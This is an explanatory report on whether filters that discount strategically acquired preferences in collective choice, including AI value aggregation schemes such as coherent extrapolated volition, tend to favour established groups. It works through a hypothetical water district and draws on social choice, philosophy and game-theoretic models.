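# Who decides which preferences are strategic, and whether the decision favours established groups

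## What a strategic-preference filter is, and the objection to it

A preference filter is a rule that removes or discounts some preferences before aggregation, the step that combines many people's preferences into one ranking, goal or decision. An election is a familiar example of aggregation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts votes, preferences, judgments and welfare among the things a group may aggregate.

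A strategic-preference filter targets preferences that people really hold but acquired or strengthened because holding them brings an advantage in dealings with others. The idea could apply to any collective choice. It is especially appealing in proposals to set an AI system's goals from what people want, because a very powerful system would give everyone a strong incentive to hold whatever preferences get counted. The objection is that incentives shape nearly every preference to some degree. Whoever writes or applies the criteria (the designer) therefore has a great deal of latitude, and may unintentionally keep the values of long-established groups and discard those of newly organised ones.

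### Why some theorists filter before they count

The older literature on filtering began with hateful preferences rather than strategic ones. The legal scholar Howard Chang retells a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a majority so dislikes a small minority that merely knowing of its presence distresses them. If social welfare is the sum of everyone's satisfaction, removing the minority might raise it. R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, replied that no real hatred is intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that any hatred, however mild, can outweigh it if the ratio of haters to victims is large enough. If each of N haters gains g from the removal and each of n victims loses L, the removal raises total satisfaction whenever N/n is greater than L/g.

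In work from 1977, the economist John Harsanyi dealt with the problem by using what he called a censored utility function, which leaves out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Chang reports that Harsanyi justified this from within utilitarianism. We take an interest in other people's preferences out of general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but Harsanyi excludes the hostile part of his personality.

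Not everyone accepts that such an exclusion treats people equally. Ronald Dworkin went further than Harsanyi and argued for ignoring all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people should get, because he thought counting them meant counting some people twice. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees with Dworkin that they should be excluded but concedes that the double-counting argument begs the question, since counting them looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they should not count. The same problem arises with strategic preferences.

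The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the practice its name. In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in 1986, Goodin (1995) argued that theorists who meet a vicious preference turn too quickly to individual rights, and should first see whether they can clean up the preferences themselves. He distinguished two kinds of filter. An output filter removes certain options however much support they have, as a constitutional right usually does, but the objectionable preferences still influence the choice among the options that remain. An input filter leaves those preferences out of the count, so they have no influence at all.

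Some of Goodin's grounds for laundering come from the person's own preferences. For example, an addict's wish to be free of a craving gives others a reason to disregard the craving. Another ground is a bargain he calls reciprocal forbearance, in which each person gives up meddlesome preferences on condition that everyone else does too. Goodin also saw a political risk, which is that officials need enough discretion to override a mistaken preference, but too much would make them unaccountable to the citizens they act for.

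Most of this reasoning applies poorly to strategic preferences. Harsanyi judges a preference by what it is for, while a strategic-preference filter depends on how someone came to have it, so two people might want the same thing equally strongly and only one of their preferences would pass. The addict's case does not help either, because someone who cultivated a preference because it brings leverage is presumably glad to have it. Reciprocal forbearance fits best, since people might well agree to give up such leverage if everyone else did, but they would then need a way to tell who had broken the agreement.

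### A water district

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical case in which a valley's water district has to set priorities for its reservoir. The district surveys the residents, weights each answer by how strongly the resident feels, and adds up the results.

The landowners flood their hay meadows every spring, as their grandparents did. They value the practice for its own sake, and it has also long given them hay and a secure claim on the water. A tenants' union, formed two years ago, values shared access to public taps, garden plots and a stretch of shore where anyone may swim. The lakeside households learned that strong feelings get extra weight, so they met weekly, dwelt on every fall in the water level, and trained themselves to have intense demands. They now feel real anguish when the reservoir drops by a few centimetres, and none of them lies on the survey.

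The lakeside households' preference is strategic in the most straightforward sense. Strategic preferences differ from three other things a designer might want to screen out.

Strategic misreporting means stating a preference one does not hold in order to change the outcome. A landowner misreports if he would be content with half the spring flow but asks for all of it because he expects the district to split the difference. Better information about what he wants would expose him, but it would not help with the lakeside households, who sincerely hold the preferences they state.

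An adaptive preference is one shaped by limited options. For example, a tenant whose family could never use the shore may sincerely say that she has no interest in swimming. Her indifference gives her no leverage over anyone, and the usual worry is that such preferences harm the person who has them.

An antisocial preference is a desire for someone else to be harmed, as when a resident spitefully wants his neighbour's garden to wither. He may gain nothing from this preference and may have held it since childhood.

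The categories are fairly clear in theory, but one person's preferences can fall into several of them over time. Suppose the tenant joins the union and, after a year of meetings, finds that she wants to swim after all. She may have shed an adaptive preference. But a designer might have only the dates and the union's minutes, in which an organiser remarks that the district will find a common demand harder to ignore. The designer could then record the same change as the acquisition of a strategic preference, and both descriptions may be partly true.

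### The case for a filter

If preferences count as they stand, people can gain by changing them. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examines this problem for AI systems that would take their values from society as a whole in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024). In his opening example, someone who wants such a system to adopt a particular ethical outlook could kill everyone who holds a different one. A system designed to follow the combined values of everyone alive would then act on the survivors' shared outlook. Milder methods include disinformation and the forced assimilation of a minority. Baum points out that these methods favour people with money, political control and few scruples over people with better arguments.

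This is the best reason to want a filter. It also weakens any reply that the district should simply count the preferences it finds, because doing so is hardly neutral if only some people have the means to manufacture them.

People can manipulate themselves as well as others. Baum's example is tactical voting, a form of misreporting, and he cites results by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showing that under common conditions no voting rule can remove the incentive for it. The lakeside households went further and changed their preference as well as their answer. Their extra weight reduces that of the landowners and the tenants, who now have a reason to train themselves in the same way. If they do, the water might go roughly where it would have gone anyway, with everyone in the valley more distressed about it.

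It is hard to say which changes a filter should undo. Baum defines manipulation as any action that alters society's combined values so that the result suits the actor better. This definition is so broad that teaching ethics can qualify. It also covers the campaign for women's suffrage, which he classes as a good manipulation because it led to a better account of who should have a say. A filter that caught everything within the definition would therefore have caught the suffragists. Their example concerns who counts, which is separate from what anyone wants, though a new movement often changes both.

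A designer needs a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. Baum argues that this standard cannot come from society's combined values, because it helps determine what those values are and the reasoning would be circular. He makes the same point about three decisions that precede any aggregation: who has standing, how to measure what they value, and how to combine the measurements. Each has several ethically defensible answers, so a designer could choose the one most likely to produce the outcome he privately favours, and nobody could fault the choice by looking at it alone.

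### Coherent extrapolated volition

Among AI proposals, coherent extrapolated volition is the most explicit about whose values count and in what form. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed it as a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The system would work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they diverge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer account, specifies that the wishes counted are those of people now living. The system would take in only those desires that a person would want it to take in.

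One of Yudkowsky's illustrations is close to a motive test. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Inspecting Fred's mind and its history shows that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated less, so the system leaves it out. Yudkowsky says that humans cannot carry out this inspection. Between humans, he recommends going no further than the other person would readily agree to, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's real will while Fred protested. A water district is in the same position as that politician, because it cannot inspect people's minds either.

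Extrapolation might exclude the lakeside households' anguish if wiser versions of them came to regret the training. But asking what a person would want counted offers little protection by itself, because the households acquired the anguish solely to have it counted.

The proposed weighting also tends to favour established groups, though its criteria sound reasonable. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, and suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. Agreement would count for more where people backed their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. In the valley, weight for emotion favours the lakeside households. Weight for settled philosophy would tend to favour the landowners, who have had generations to settle theirs, over a union that has had two years. This is a small example and should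 not be given too much weight, because Yudkowsky demoted these rules to optional additions later in the same essay.

Yudkowsky gives a related warning about intensity in a note he added to Arbital in 2023 and credits to Thomas Cederborg. It concerns one scheme for bargaining among people's wishes, in which a randomly chosen person dictates the outcome if people fail to agree. Suppose 1% of the population would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. The threat of a 1% chance of hell then lets that group demand nearly everything. Yudkowsky specifies that these people genuinely want this and are not bluffing, so a check for misreporting would miss them, as it would miss the lakeside households.

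Yudkowsky acknowledged that the designer still makes choices under his proposal. He wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers' starting point could have enormous effects. One of his aims was to give people no motive to fight over that starting point. His main safeguard is that the system could rewrite its own rules if humanity's extrapolated wishes called for it. But he also conceded that different acceptable starting points might lead to different stable endpoints. If so, a preference that the initial rule discounts may never regain the influence needed to change that rule.

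Arbital anticipates the complaint that whoever picks the method of combining people's wishes has in effect picked the result. Its answer is that designers can at least look for the method least like being a jerk to everyone else. This is a decent reply to the charge of selfishness but a weaker reply to the charge of error, because a designer with no selfish aims can still sort the valley's preferences wrongly.

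### The objection in four premises

The objection to a strategic-preference filter has four premises, and each has a name here because they stand or fall on different evidence.

1. **Incentives:** incentives partly shape nearly every preference.
2. **Discretion:** whoever separates strategic preferences from the rest therefore needs discretion.
3. **Bias:** that discretion tends to favour established groups.
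4. **Legitimacy:** a filter that favours them in this way lacks legitimacy.

An established group, such as the landowners, had its organisation, resources and recognised values before the filter existed. The tenants' union is a newly organised group, meaning that its members recently formed their shared preferences or first voiced them.

The incentives premise is partly empirical, so field studies and experiments on how people form preferences are relevant to it. But even if incentives influence every preference, it does not follow that every preference is strategic. Prices shape what people like to eat, for example, but a taste for cheap lentils gives nobody leverage over anyone. A workable test for telling strategic preferences from others would greatly weaken the objection.

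The discretion premise also depends mainly on whether such a test exists. Philosophical argument can help determine whether a line can be drawn in principle. Formal models can show how often a filter errs even when its definition is clear, and the record of courts and agencies that have had to judge people's motives shows how much judgment the task takes in practice. A mechanical rule would avoid discretion. For instance, the district might discount any preference less than five years old. Applying that rule takes no judgment, but it would discount the tenants' preferences and not the landowners'. Showing that a filter can work without discretion would therefore not be enough to answer the objection.

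The objection depends mainly on the bias premise. In the valley, the union's reasons for wanting shared access are on paper, including tactical remarks, because it adopted them two years ago in meetings with minutes. The landowners' attachment to spring flooding may owe as much to the advantage it brought them, but it formed long ago and left no written record. Even a fair-minded designer who goes by the available evidence will therefore find more signs of strategy among the tenants.

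Two different errors can result. If the union's preference does not meet the filter's own definition of strategic, removing it is a wrongful exclusion. If both the union's and the landowners' preferences meet the definition, the error is applying it only to the union. This mechanism is plausible, but establishing a tendency to favour established groups requires comparisons, drawn from experiments on how people judge the motives of insiders and newcomers, the decisions of courts and agencies, and the behaviour of deployed systems that discount coordinated support. Finding that such bodies err about equally in both directions, or are harder on established groups, would count against the premise.

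The legitimacy premise is a moral claim that no experiment will settle, but evidence about two procedural remedies bears on it indirectly. One remedy is to publish the criteria. The other is contestability, which lets those affected challenge a classification, or the criterion behind it, before someone with the power to change it. If these remedies catch most of the errors, a filter with some remaining bias may be legitimate enough, much as courts are legitimate despite convicting some innocent people. The filter also has to be compared with a real alternative. Without a filter, the lakeside households keep their extra weight and anyone with the money to shape other people's wants keeps that advantage, so the tenants could lose out either way.

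## The philosophical argument: can the line be drawn in principle?

A designer who wants to remove strategic preferences needs a test to distinguish them from other preferences, and there are four obvious candidates. Under an origin test, a preference fails if an incentive helped to cause it. Under an intention test, it fails if the person adopted it to gain an advantage. Under a persistence test, it fails if it would fade once the advantage was gone. Under an endorsement test, it fails if the person would disown it on learning how it arose.

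The table applies each test to the three groups in the water district. It generously assumes that the designer knows the full history of everyone's preferences.

| Test | Landowners | Tenants' union | Lakeside households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Probably fail | Partly fail | Fail |
| Intention | Pass | Mostly pass | Fail |
| Persistence | Probably pass | Uncertain | Pass, if the training worked |
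| Endorsement | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The intention test comes closest to the result most people would expect, that only the lakeside households fail. It still gives some wrong results, and a designer applying it with ordinary evidence would get more.

### Where each test goes wrong

A strategic preference is one that a person acquires or strengthens because holding it brings an advantage in dealings with others. "Because" can refer to a cause or a purpose. In the origin test, it means a cause, which the person may be unaware of.

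On that reading, the landowners fail the test if their grandparents kept flooding the meadows partly to hold a secure claim on the water. That claim is an advantage over others, though the hay is not, so an incentive would have helped to cause the landowners' attachment to the practice. The tenants and the lakeside households also responded to incentives, so nearly everyone fails, although in practice the designer would fail only the people whose incentives left a record.

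One repair is to look only at the living person's history. A landowner who learned to love the flooded meadows at age six was not responding to any incentive, so that preference passes the test. But suppose the lakeside households bring up their children to feel anguish whenever the reservoir drops. The children are not responding to an incentive either, so the preference passes after one generation. Any group that lasts long enough can hand down its strategic preferences in this way. The repaired test therefore favours established groups even if its designer has no bias.

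The intention test gives the right answer about the lakeside households, who planned it all. The tenants are harder to judge because a union has many members with different motives. The organiser's remark about a common demand gave the tenants a reason to speak together, but it did not give any of them a reason to start wanting to swim. A designer who treats that remark as evidence of why they want the shore is confusing the campaign's tactics with the origin of its members' wants. Removing their preference on that ground would be a wrongful exclusion.

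The intention test also lets through people who drift into a useful preference. A lakeside family might never go to the meetings but find that officials return its calls faster when it is upset. Over several years, without planning to, the family might become easier to upset. It would then have the same leverage as its neighbours.

Philosophers who write about equality discuss a related case, the deliberately cultivated expensive taste. Suppose a resident teaches himself to enjoy only plants that need watering twice a day, and now needs far more water than his neighbours to be equally content. He did this on purpose, but for pleasure rather than leverage, so he passes the intention test. His neighbours could still fairly object to giving him a larger share, because they can dispute who should bear the burden of his taste without accusing him of strategy. Many people would be more lenient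 with someone who grew up with the same taste and never chose it, which is another way in which inherited preferences are treated more favourably than cultivated ones.

The case also suggests a milder remedy than exclusion. The district could count the gardener's wish as one resident's wish and give it no extra weight for its intensity. It could likewise count the lakeside households' wish for a full reservoir but ignore the strength that the training added. It would then have to work out how strongly they would have felt without the training.

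The persistence test is meant to find that out. The district could announce that strong feelings no longer earn extra weight, wait a while, and survey everyone again. Anyone who had only been exaggerating would stop. But the lakeside households trained themselves until their anguish was real, and it may outlast the reason for it by years, so more thorough training makes them more likely to pass the test.

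The tenants have the opposite problem. Suppose the district makes it clear that no union will ever influence the reservoir, which removes the advantage of organising. Some tenants may stop hoping for access to the shore and then stop wanting it. This would be an adaptive preference, but in the second survey it would disappear along with its incentive, as a strategic one would. The landowners' attachment has also been sustained for generations by family stories and spring festivals, so it would probably survive the loss of the water claim even if that claim was the original reason for it.

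All three groups would probably pass the endorsement test. The tenants are proud that organising changed what they want, the landowners like the story about their grandparents, and the lakeside households know exactly how their anguish arose and are glad to have it. The test is most likely to exclude scrupulous people for having doubts. A tenant might want a garden plot, for example, but feel uneasy that she first wanted it to please a friend on the union's committee. The test also favours old preferences, because people who have forgotten how a preference arose have no origin to disown.

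### Self-determination

The same problem comes up in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with people's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how people's preferences change as they adapt to their circumstances, learn, reflect, or deliberately practise something in order to appreciate it. If a change comes from better information, one can at least call the new preference better informed, but other changes give no such basis for ranking the new preference above the old one. To avoid shifting people's preferences in undesirable ways, an AI system would therefore need to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate value change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Nora Ammann for this distinction and add that it is not obvious how to draw it.

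Ammann suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. She compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks learning to listen. The other joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, so any moral difference must lie in how they got it. A person who picks up the taste from a recommendation algorithm falls somewhere in between.

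The lakeside households do very well by this standard. They chose their training, ran it themselves and could have stopped after any meeting. The landowners do worse, since a child has little control over what her family brings her up to love. So a standard based on how preferences form need not favour old preferences, and this one tends to favour new ones. But it is the wrong standard for a strategic-preference filter. Self-determination matters to whether someone wronged the person while her preference was forming, whereas the complaint about the lakeside households is that their preference burdens other people.

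The criterion has critics even for its own purpose. One objection is that some changes are like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway would be dangerous. A person might sensibly commit herself to a change that she cannot halt, and might approve of it both now and later, when she knows more. Ammann grants that her criterion will rule out some good changes. She is reluctant to appeal to what a wiser version of the person would accept, partly because nobody knows what that version would accept and partly because there may be more than one.

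Another critic denies that people's deepest values should change, and holds that what looks like a change in values is usually a change in how people pursue them. On this view, the tenants may always have wanted somewhere cool to take their children, and the union showed them that the shore was such a place. A filter applied to ends would then have nothing new to remove. But the critic concedes that people don't separate means from ends well in their own minds. A designer working from a survey would find it even harder to tell them apart.

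### Looking for the preference underneath

A designer who tries to find a person's real preference by subtracting the effect of the incentive from her strategic one assumes that she has a real preference underneath. Economists have tried a similar method with mistakes. When a person's choices are inconsistent, they treat some of them as errors and reconstruct what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists use psychology to explain the shell but take the inner agent's rationality for granted.

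One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who had just received a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked whether they would sell it back, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, a mug or some cash, so the gap looks irrational, but the result does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers chose a snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier. This does not show which snack they truly preferred.

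The tenant who came to want to swim after a year of union meetings is in a similar position. Without the union, she would have other incentives, such as staying on good terms with her landlord. The designer has to choose one set of circumstances as the baseline. The obvious choice is her circumstances before the union, but that defines what she really wants as what she would want under the older arrangement.

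Infante and colleagues accept that the true preference is sometimes clear. When energy suppliers sell exactly the same product, it is reasonable to assume that customers want to pay less, and to call it a mistake when a complicated tariff leads them to pay more. The offers can be ranked by price, whatever the customer's state of mind. A designer has no comparable ranking for deciding whether the tenant's enthusiasm or her earlier indifference is correct.

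Thoma (2020), discussing a book in which Sugden developed the critique, calls it powerful. But *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a way to purify preferences without an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how well she reasons. Her purified preferences would be the ones that make her attitudes coherent. Even if this works, it does not help with strategic preferences, because the lakeside households' attitudes may fit together perfectly.

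### Whether a bad origin proves too much

An origin test resembles what philosophers call a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by showing where it came from. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the idea with a pill. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. They conclude that our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them and does not track moral truth.

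The obvious worry is that if natural selection shaped all our values, this argument discredits all of them, including any we might use to decide what to do next. Dale and Saad note that some philosophers reject debunking arguments because they overgeneralise to other beliefs. They regard the global versions, which target every value in a domain such as morality, as arguably the least plausible. Local versions target particular values, such as favouring one's own species, and leave others available for correcting them. The argument that no preference should count because incentives shape them all has the same weakness as a global debunking argument. A complaint about the lakeside households' training is local, so it does not discredit everything else that people in the valley want.

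Beliefs also differ from preferences in that they are supposed to be true, which is why the pill undermines the belief about baobab trees. If a pill gave someone a love of swimming, she would still love swimming, and there would be no fact for her to be wrong about. Dale and Saad similarly argue that nobody can debunk etiquette by pointing to its evolutionary origins, because our attitudes determine its rules. Debunking does not work on a plain desire, though it might work on a preference that rests on a belief, such as a landowner's wish to exclude newcomers because he thinks they deserve less water.

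A strategic origin must therefore count against a preference for some other reason. The best one is probably that rewarding such preferences gives everybody a reason to acquire them and puts anyone who does not at a disadvantage. Because this reason concerns what people will do if the reward continues, it supports a narrower filter, one that removes only preferences people acquired in response to the district's own way of counting. Such a filter would exclude the preferences of the lakeside households, who trained themselves after learning about the extra weight, and would leave most of the other groups' preferences alone. This is the most defensible version of the idea, but a group whose members already had strong feelings when the rule came in would still get the extra weight without having to change.

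Debunking can also apply to the filter itself. Dale and Saad suggest that a procedure might refuse to count preferences thoroughly shaped by discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders. But they add that an argument from origins could instead discredit a restriction. In their example, people exclude the preferences of digital minds because of a bias that traces back to our ancestors' opportunities for cooperation, and exposing that source would undermine the exclusion. Similarly, a designer who feels that the landowners' attachment is authentic and the tenants' is manufactured may simply be more used to landowners, so if origins matter, the origin of that feeling needs examining too.

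Dale and Saad recommend that an AI system err towards revising its values too little in response to such arguments. A mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, while people can correct a missed change later. The same caution would favour a light filter in the valley, provided the district could revisit its decisions. But Dale and Saad acknowledge that, with the approach they propose, waiting is not always safer. If the lakeside households control the reservoir for one dry summer, the tenants' gardens will be dead before anyone corrects the error.

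### Differences of degree and the choice of a threshold

The fact that incentives partly shape every preference does not show that no line is defensible. Let s be the share, from 0 to 1, of a preference's strength that comes from the advantage it brings in dealings with others. If s is above zero for nearly every preference, a filter that removes every preference with s above zero will remove nearly all of them. But a preference with s at 0.9 may still deserve different treatment from one with s at 0.2. People often draw lines through continuous quantities, as they do with speed limits. A limit of 50 or 48 kilometres an hour is much better than no limit, even though there is no deep reason to prefer one to the other.

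The comparison with speed is imperfect, because a car has a speed whether or not anyone measures it, while s may have no definite value. Suppose the tenant came to want access to the shore only because she had both a stifling flat and a year of union meetings. Removing either cause would remove the whole preference, so this method makes each responsible for 100% of it, and the shares add up to 200%. The designer can divide responsibility between the two causes, but any division is partly a convention. This problem is less serious for the lakeside households, because their training explains almost all of the added intensity however the shares are calculated.

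Even where s has a value, errors in estimating it can decide who loses. Suppose the true figure is 0.4 for both the landowners and the tenants. The designer estimates 0.55 for the tenants because of the union's minutes, and 0.3 for the landowners because of the lack of old records. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.55 then excludes the tenants and keeps the landowners. A gradual discount that weights each preference by 1 − s still favours the landowners, giving them 0.7 and the tenants 0.45, when both should get 0.6.

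So a difference of degree can support a line, and the lakeside households can reasonably fall on the wrong side of it. The disagreement is over everyone in the middle, where the choice of threshold determines which group gains. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task in choosing values for AI is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, not to identify the one true moral theory. Similarly, if no number is uniquely correct, a threshold's authority has to come mostly from how people chose it, and it would help if they chose it before knowing which groups would fall on the wrong side.

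### Who can choose the standard

Letting the residents choose the threshold would be the democratic answer, but it is circular in the way Baum describes, because the threshold helps determine which preferences count in choosing it.

Suppose the valley has 100 residents, of whom 40 are landowners, 35 are tenants and 25 belong to lakeside households. The district proposes to disregard any preference less than five years old, including preferences about the filter itself. If everyone is counted, the tenants and lakeside households defeat the proposal by 60 to 40. If the filter is already in force, their recently formed opinions about it do not count, and the landowners approve it by 40 to 0. Each rule wins under its own method of counting, so the district keeps whichever rule it started with. A rule that lost under its own method would be hard to defend, but winning that way gives a rule little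 support.

Baum reports that Mahendra Prasad, who has written on social choice and AI, calls this the "democratic imposition problem". The designers of a collective procedure want its legitimacy to come from how it works, but they have to impose some values to set it up.

A designer may have to impose an ethical view even to condemn obvious abuses. Baum gives three grounds for calling a manipulation bad: an existing collective process opposes it, it worsens the choice of who counts or how to count them, or an independent ethical theory condemns it. He tests these on the killing of people with rival values. If the rule is to count all living adults, the killings do not make the count less accurate, because the dead no longer have standing. The objection has to come from the law or from an independent ethical theory. In an authoritarian country, where no collective process made the law, only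 the ethical theory is left.

The lakeside training is far less serious but has the same structure. No bylaw forbids it, and the survey accurately measures the anguish it causes. The objection that it is unfair to the neighbours therefore depends on a view of fairness that the designer brings to the survey.

Every method of combining preferences needs prior decisions of this kind, so the argument does not apply only to filters. Even a district with no filter has to decide who counts as a resident, when to hold the survey and whether to weight answers by intensity. Gabriel argues that when AI systems learn values from human behaviour, someone must decide whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths and fundamentalists. Satisfying the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed also requires applying "a corrective lens or filter" to the preferences they actually show.

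Taking preferences as they are also means accepting whatever produced them. Baum gives the example of Indigenous peoples, who tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do. Without genocide, they would be a larger share of humanity and those values would carry more weight today. A system that counts everyone now alive without accounting for this history in effect rewards the killing. Gabriel raises a related concern about people who want less because deprivation has lowered their expectations. An AI system that acted only on their preferences could be relying on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. In the valley, an unfiltered survey taken before the union existed would have recorded many tenants as having no interest in the shore.

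For reasons like these, Baum rejects doing nothing about manipulation. He also doubts that abandoning preferences would solve the problem, because designers can manipulate the choice of any ethical framework. A system that maximised happiness, for instance, could be manipulated by someone who altered how much happiness certain beings could feel.

Filters do differ from simpler rules in how many judgments they require and what those judgments are about. Baum sorts manipulations by whether they happen when designers write the rules or when the system is running. Designers might give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or draw district boundaries to suit themselves. Once the system is running, outsiders might kill their rivals or forcibly assimilate them. The lakeside households manipulated a running system by changing the values it would measure. A filter makes that harder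 for residents, but it adds a decision to the design and so gives the designer another opportunity for manipulation.

The district could instead give every resident equal weight. It also couldn't justify this decision by residents' combined preferences without circularity, but it would make the decision only once and in general terms, and anyone could check the arithmetic. Equal weighting would remove most of the reward for training oneself to feel anguish, and nobody would need to examine anyone's motives. However, a tenant who urgently needs a tap would count for no more than a neighbour with a mild opinion about it. Where strength of feeling is important information, this drawback may be serious enough to justify a filter.

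Baum also suggests a hybrid in which an independent ethical standard sets limits on collective choice. For example, the district could guarantee every household enough water for drinking and washing and decide the rest according to the residents' preferences. Someone would still have to choose the guaranteed amount, but nobody could lose that water because a designer misjudged why they wanted it.

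### Who sounds sincere

Another way to set the standard is to have the residents discuss it. Deliberative democrats believe that collective decisions gain legitimacy when citizens give one another reasons rather than simply adding up their votes. At a public meeting in the valley, each group might explain why it wants the water and how it came to want it.

Sanders (1997), in *Against Deliberation*, challenged the assumption that such a discussion is neutral. According to Scudder (2015), Sanders and the political theorist Iris Young both argued that a forum that permits only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups that communicate through emotional speech or rhetoric. Sanders also held that deliberation depends on a wider social commitment to equality, which deliberation cannot create by itself and can weaken.

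The charge matters for a filter because the intention and endorsement tests both depend on people's accounts of themselves. A landowner who has spoken at district meetings for thirty years can describe spring flooding as stewardship, while a tenant who is angry about a summer without water may sound as if someone has put her up to it, even if she is just as sincere. The argument gives a reason to expect listeners to misjudge sincerity in this way, but it cannot show how often they do.

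Jane Mansbridge and other deliberative theorists argued in 2010 that self-interest belongs in deliberation when people state it openly. This answers part of the charge, because people would no longer need to present what they want as a disinterested principle. On this view, a filter should treat the organiser's tactical remark as ordinary politics rather than as evidence against the tenants. An intention test that counted the remark as evidence would also give every group a reason to keep such remarks out of its minutes, and groups with experienced advisers would find this easiest.

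The lakeside households could be just as open and tell the meeting that they trained themselves to feel anguish because the survey rewarded it. That would be a good reason to let them speak, but not to give their anguish extra weight.

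## Formal models: why preferences become strategic and how a filter errs

A preference brings an advantage only if something responds to it. In the valley, neighbours may give way to a household that obviously cares a lot about the water level, and the district's survey gives that household extra weight. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both kinds of response. Their models help explain how strategic preferences could be common even where nobody schemes. They also suggest that a district could remove some of the advantage by changing how it counts preferences, without judging anyone's motives.

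### A preference that pays because others respond

In a simple example, two firms sell the same product and have no costs. If firm 1 makes q1 units and firm 2 makes q2, every unit sells for 12 − q1 − q2. A firm that cares only about profit does best by subtracting its rival's output from 12 and making half of what remains. When both firms do this, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

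Now suppose that firm 1's owner comes to value each unit at 3 for its own sake, perhaps out of pride in the product. She acts as if the price were 3 higher, so she wants to make (15 − q2)/2 units. Her rival can see that she will produce heavily whatever he does, so he cuts back to avoid driving the price down further. She ends up making 6 units and he makes 3. The price falls to 3, so his profit is 9 and hers, not counting the pride, is 18. Caring about something besides money has raised her profit from 16. It peaks when she values each unit at 3, falls back to 16 when she values it at 6, and is lower still beyond that.

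Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *What to maximize if you must* that the example is typical. In almost every game (a situation in which people's results depend on one another's choices), a player benefits from some degree of distortion in her payoffs, because opponents respond to it. This holds for almost any family of distortions, meaning a range that passes through zero, the point where the player cares only about her real payoff. One such range runs from spite to altruism. The theorem leaves open which direction helps, and a little spite may help in a game where a little altruism would hurt.

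The proof compares the profit the owner loses by departing from her best choice with the profit she gains when her rival responds. Suppose her pride in each unit were worth only 0.3 to her. If her rival went on making 4 units, she would make 4.15 and earn 15.98 instead of 16. A small departure from her best choice barely lowers her profit, but her rival cuts his output in proportion to her pride. He cuts back to 3.9 units, and she makes 4.2 and earns 16.38.

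Nobody has to plan this. Heifetz and colleagues model a population in which people with higher real payoffs become more common or more influential, for example because others imitate them or because their children learn the same outlook. Such a population never settles on caring only about real payoffs. If the landowning families who plainly would never give up the spring flow were the ones who kept it, a love of flooded meadows could have spread among landowners without anyone adopting it for advantage.

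The advantage shrinks as others acquire the same distortion. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in a working-paper version of *What to Maximize If You Must*, calculate where this process ends in games like this one. They assume products that are not quite identical, but their formula also works for the two firms here. By that formula, each owner ends up valuing a unit at 2.4 for its own sake. Each firm would make 4.8 units and earn 11.52, well below the 16 it would earn if neither owner had changed. Customers would pay 2.4 instead of 4, so a contest that hurts everyone in it may still benefit outsiders.

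People can also get the advantage without changing their own preferences. The theorem implies that a player can usually gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from her own. The landowners could choose their most stubborn neighbour to negotiate for them, and a filter that examined only the other landowners' preferences would not detect the strategy.

### When the advantage disappears

Opponents must at least partly observe the preference. If the rival could not tell what the first owner valued, he would keep making 4 units. She would make 5.5, the price would fall to 2.5, and she would earn 13.75, less than she earned before she took pride in the product.

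The working paper also covers players who observe each other's preferences only some of the time. With the numbers above, the distortion that survives is 2.4 if the owners always observe each other, about 1.3 if they do so half the time, about 0.3 if they do so one time in ten, and zero if they never do. In another version, players can give up some payoff to make their preferences look more distorted than they are. They end up with a real distortion, which they also exaggerate. A lakeside household might similarly feel real anguish and also overstate it, so a designer who finds some exaggeration cannot conclude that the rest is invented.

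A filter that used the observability condition as its criterion would apply only to preferences that other people could see. Organising is largely a matter of making preferences visible, so the filter would apply to a tenant's wish to swim once she joined the union, but not if she had kept it to herself.

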